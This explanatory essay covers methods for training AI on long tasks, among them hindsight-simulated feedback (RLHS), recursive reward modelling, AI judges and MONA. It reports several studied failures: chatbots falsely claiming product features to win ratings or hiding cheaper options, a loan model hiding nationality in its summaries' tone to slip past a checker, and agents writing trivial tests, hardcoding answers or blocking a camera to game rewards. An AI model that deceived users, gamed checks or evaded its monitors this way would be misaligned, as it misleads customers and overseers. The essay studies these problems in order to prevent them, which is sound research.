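Comparisons might train behaviour that lasts longer than a person can watch, but only if labellers can rely on something other than their own observation. They can judge simulated outcomes or small parts of a large task, get help from AI systems, or approve each step because they expect it to turn out well. Most of the evidence comes from tasks short enough for a person to check in full, so it doesn't show how well these methods would work on tasks that take months.

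### Feedback after a simulated outcome

A labeler who judges a conversation as soon as it ends has to guess its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that the AI system can influence this guess. A chatbot that exaggerates what a product can do makes the customer expect a good purchase, and the customer rates the chatbot before discovering the exaggeration. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the labeler gives feedback after a program simulates what happens next.

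In the main test of RLHS, a chatbot advises a customer on three products. The chatbot has each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask about the features. In one example, the customer wants the cheapest television with 8K (very high) resolution. Options A and C both have 8K and cost \$1,860 and \$1,438. Option B costs \$1,010, but its resolution is not specified. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that B had 8K, so the customer chose B. A chatbot trained with RLHS recommended C.

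Liang and colleagues assign a score of −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the required feature, and 0 if the customer buys nothing. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores $1{,}438/1{,}860\approx0.77$.

The training works as follows:

1. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays a customer who talks to the chatbots of two stores and decides what to buy.
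2. The same model simulates the outcome, such as whether the purchased television has 8K. With immediate feedback, the system skips this step.
3. The model then judges which store gave the better service.
4. The chatbot trains on 10,000 such comparisons, using either a reward model or DPO.

The table shows the results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Liang and colleagues converted the satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1.

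| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | Purchase score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | After simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would have done better to buy nothing. The researchers found the same pattern when chatbots recommended restaurants or online courses. Training on immediate feedback about shopping also lowered a model's accuracy at recognising made-up answers to general questions from 57% to 50%, while RLHS raised it slightly, to 58%.

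Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, across ten scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
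| Wanted to send the product back | 64% | 23% |

The ratings given before the outcome were almost the same, so comparing the conversations alone would hardly have revealed which chatbot was misleading people. The study shows the value of feedback given after the outcome, but a single fact determined whether a purchase was good, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance. The study therefore doesn't show that a program can predict the effects of advice about a career or an illness.

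### When the simulation is wrong

RLHS replaces the labeler's guess about the future with a simulator's prediction. Liang and colleagues argue that this is an improvement even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the chatbot can't influence the prediction. The simulator can determine whether the television has 8K without using the conversation, so a false claim by the chatbot can't change the result.

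To test a weaker simulator, the researchers replaced Llama-3.1-70B with the chatbot's own, much smaller model. In the runs that trained with a reward model, this lowered the purchase score from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 for immediate feedback.

A consistent error could do more harm. If a simulator always predicts that cheap dishwashers last twenty years, labelers will prefer chatbots that recommend them. Chatbots would then learn to give bad advice without deceiving anyone. The test with the smaller model provides little evidence about such errors, because the simulator only had to predict simple outcomes.

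A correct simulation can also leave out something important. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two suitable models cost \$950 and \$770, but the RLHS chatbot mentioned only the more expensive one. A simulation that covers only the purchased dishwasher would confirm that its racks are adjustable but wouldn't reveal the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this could encourage a chatbot to hide prices. They also tested a version that reveals all the relevant information, but outside a simulation people rarely learn how every alternative would have turned out.

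The simulation has to stop somewhere, too. If it covers $N$ steps and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the estimated difference in value between two policies is wrong by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is about 36 after 100 steps and 0.65 after 500. This assumes that the simulation is accurate and that labelers can take in what happened over 500 steps. In the shopping task they could, because one sentence could describe the outcome.

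### Judging the parts of a long task

Another approach, recursive reward modelling, divides the work of judging. Jan Leike and colleagues proposed it in 2018 in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. People first train agents on tasks they can judge themselves, then use those agents to help judge harder tasks. To judge a novel, for example, a person could use one agent that summarises the plot and another that looks for contradictions. Agents trained on these judgments can help judge still harder tasks.

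In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues had a language model summarise short sections of a book, then combine and summarise those summaries until only one remained. Labelers gave feedback on individual summaries, so they didn't have to read the whole book.

Suppose a book has 100,000 words and each summary is a tenth as long as its source. Summaries of the book's hundred 1,000-word sections total 10,000 words. Ten further summaries reduce these to 1,000 words, and a final one reduces them to 100. Judging any one of the 111 summaries requires reading only about 1,100 words.

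The method produced sensible summaries of whole books, but they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. One difficulty is that a passage's importance may depend on something much later. A labeler judging a summary of chapter 2 may see no harm in leaving out a remark about a locked door, even though the remark explains the murder in chapter 30. If the first summary leaves it out, no later summary can include it. Labelers therefore have to assume that good parts will make a good whole, and training with a reward model that scores single steps relies on a similar assumption.

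Language models can now read a whole book at once, so they no longer need to divide it to summarise it, but labelers still have the same limits. The idea of judging small parts continued in research on mathematical reasoning, where people or programs score each step of a solution as well as the final answer.

### Letting AI systems help with judging

An AI system can also read the whole recording and judge it in the labeler's place. Llama-3.1-70B supplied all the preferences that trained the RLHS chatbots. To check them, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten shopping scenarios. The model's preference matched the majority's every time, and its shopping decisions matched theirs 95% of the time.

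Ten scenarios is a small sample, and a judge that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of matching it in all ten. The conversations were also short, so we can't infer from the result how well the model would judge a run with hundreds of actions.

Agreement with people is also the wrong standard when people are mistaken. Participants rated the misleading chatbot an average of 3.74 out of 5 before they knew the outcome, and a judge that copied them perfectly would give it the same rating. Testing AI judges on cases where researchers know the truth is more informative.

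In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this with invented loan applications. A language model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in that text, even an indirect one. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

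With ordinary reinforcement learning, the first model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the checker rarely penalised it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's decisions became much worse. The model had encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant, whom it was supposed to accept, it described low debts. For an English applicant with the same income and expenses, it stressed that very little money was left over.

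The penalty probably did not teach the model to do this. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the result hardly changed. They suspect the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. Either way, a labeler who read the summary and relied on the checker would have concluded that nationality played no part.

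In a comment on Farquhar, Lindner and Shah's blog post *MONA*, a reader suggests having a person choose between two possible next steps in a long chain of reasoning while AI debaters argue for each. One debater might point out that a step only rephrases a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, which the person could easily have missed. The person would prefer steps they can understand, and a judge model would learn to imitate their choices. The comment reports no experiment. The person would have to trust the debaters to expose any important flaw, and the reader concedes that a sufficiently intelligent AI could confuse the person.

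### Approving each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues' own proposal is to judge each step by its expected consequences. They call it Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), where "myopic" means short-sighted. An overseer, the person or program that supplies the reward, estimates how much each action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent then chooses

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)\big)$$

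Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The agent's discount factor is 0, so it doesn't count later rewards. Any planning for the future has to come from the overseer, who must give approval without observing what the action leads to. The approval can come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons of single steps. If labelers judge by regret, a reward learned from their choices already works with a horizon of one step, and MONA uses that horizon by design.

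It is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers don't want. Some reward hacks take several steps, with an early action making an undeserved reward easier to get later. Farquhar and colleagues studied this in a two-step programming task. A language model first wrote ten tests for a program, and another model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. The first model then wrote the program and earned a reward for each test the program passed.

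With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a program that counts items in a list, for example, it could test only an empty list and then write code that always returns 0. MONA used the same scores but didn't pass the reward for the program back to the step in which the model wrote the tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

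Suppose the two kinds of test earn these scores:

| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the tests | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Score for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total score is higher, while MONA favours the thorough ones because they score higher in the first step.

If trivial tests also scored 0.9 in the first step, MONA would give the model no reason to avoid them. Filan (2025) raises this objection in an interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner answers that the scoring model probably gave thorough tests somewhat higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thinks this realistically represents a person who can't fully evaluate the tests but notices when they look odd. The researchers did not run an experiment that rewarded only correctness.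 MONA therefore needs an overseer who rates the first step at least slightly below the honest alternative, even if they don't recognise the whole scheme.

In the loan task, MONA achieved about the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application had little effect on the decision.

### How far the agent should plan

Both language tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues tested longer runs in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then put two boxes into the hole. An agent that delivers one box in 5 steps would earn 0.95, while one that blocks the camera and delivers both boxes in 20 steps would earn 1.80.

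The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that behaves as intended. They then varied how many steps ahead the agent planned before relying on approval for the rest. With accurate approval, an agent with a one-step horizon delivered one box, while an agent with a longer horizon learned to block the camera. When they added a lot of random error to the approval, an agent with a very short horizon failed the task, but one with a somewhat longer horizon still behaved as intended. The best horizon therefore depended on how accurate the approval was.

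The contrast was also clear when a neural network learned the task by trial and error. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the data released with the MONA paper, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it cheated in none and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

These results rely on approval calculated from a policy already known to be good, which designers of a new task wouldn't have. Heath replaced that policy with an AI overseer made of two learned models. One predicts how likely an action is to be part of intended behaviour, the other how likely it is to be part of cheating, and the approval is the first prediction minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the poor result to too little training, since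 the agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. The short training also makes the absence of cheating weak evidence that the overseer prevented it, because an agent that rarely delivers one box is unlikely to have learned the longer trick with two.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy from its results if the overseer sees no value in the early steps. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in a game that the Go program AlphaGo won against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who judged each move in advance would probably have discouraged it. In Go, discouraging such a move would only do harm, because the rules define winning exactly. But when the reward is unreliable, the overseer can't tell whether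 a strategy that nobody understands is a discovery or a way of cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes they considered limited enough to detect and correct. They designed it for systems far more capable than people. MONA agents could still surpass their overseers in some ways, for instance by working faster or by explaining a new strategy well enough to win approval.

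MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test instead of solving the problem. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, but smaller steps require more judgments and leave the overseer more of the future to predict.

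### Is a short horizon safer?

MONA's developers argue that an agent has less reason to plan for distant results if it never earns a reward for them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent can increase its training objective only by influencing the immediate reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent can also increase it by influencing later states and rewards. Lindner adds that an agent has fewer ways to deceive an overseer in one step than in ten, and that long runs can end in situations that people don't understand.

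Critics reply that a system trained on short episodes may still be able to think beyond the near future. Language models learn by predicting one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. An agent trained on fifteen-minute conversations may need to know about people's jobs, families and plans for next year to predict what they will say in the next few minutes. It could then use this knowledge to plan further ahead. Short episodes teach less about slow changes, such as a company's gradual loss of reputation, but a model can read about those.

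The experiments don't settle this point, because they measured what agents did in the training tasks, not how far ahead the agents could plan. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that MONA removes an incentive. They acknowledge in their blog post that an agent might have acquired goals other than its reward and might take a single step now that commits it to pursuing those goals later.

The other objection is that early judgments reward what merely looks good. Filan puts to Lindner Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that an overseer who approves the first paragraph of a book has to imagine the rest. If the overseer imagines a bestseller but the book will be propaganda for AI, the approval rewards the first step of a harmful plan, even though the agent is trained on one step at a time.

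The RLHS experiments support this objection. Chatbots trained on feedback given at the end of a conversation made false claims, and people were satisfied until they discovered the truth. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't solve such problems, because a single flattering or false answer is enough to win approval. Lindner nevertheless expects that in future systems, cheating over many steps will be more severe and much harder to correct.

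Letting overseers see the outcome could correct their mistakes, but it could also bring back the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and based approval on the resulting decision, instead of asking an overseer whether the summary looked useful. The model again learned to encode nationality in the summary, because the copy used it to make better decisions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore reject the kind of delayed feedback that Liang and colleagues recommend, and prefer to combine judgments made in advance with other protections against single-step cheating.

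The two sets of results are compatible. A shopping chatbot can't change whether a television has 8K, so revealing this fact makes the feedback more accurate. The loan model wrote the text that the later decision depended on, so it could influence the outcome that determined its reward. The chatbot also had some influence over its outcome, because it affected what the customer bought and therefore what the simulation revealed. The dishwasher example shows how a chatbot could exploit this by not mentioning the cheaper model. A later outcome is useful evidence to the extent that the agent can't manipulate it or choose which part of it the labeler sees.

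Judging in advance also gives overseers more work. Suppose an agent sends an email to arrange a meeting. With MONA, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone replies. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the reply and reward the agent then, and training passes the credit back to the email.

In the discussion below the blog post, MONA's developers suggest a compromise for agents that use computers, in which the overseer sees the immediate result of each action. If an agent booking a restaurant table clicks on the menu by mistake, the overseer sees the wrong page and approves going back. The agent may waste a few clicks, but the overseer doesn't have to predict what every link will do. For the email, though, the immediate result is only that the agent has sent it, so the overseer still has to guess the reply.
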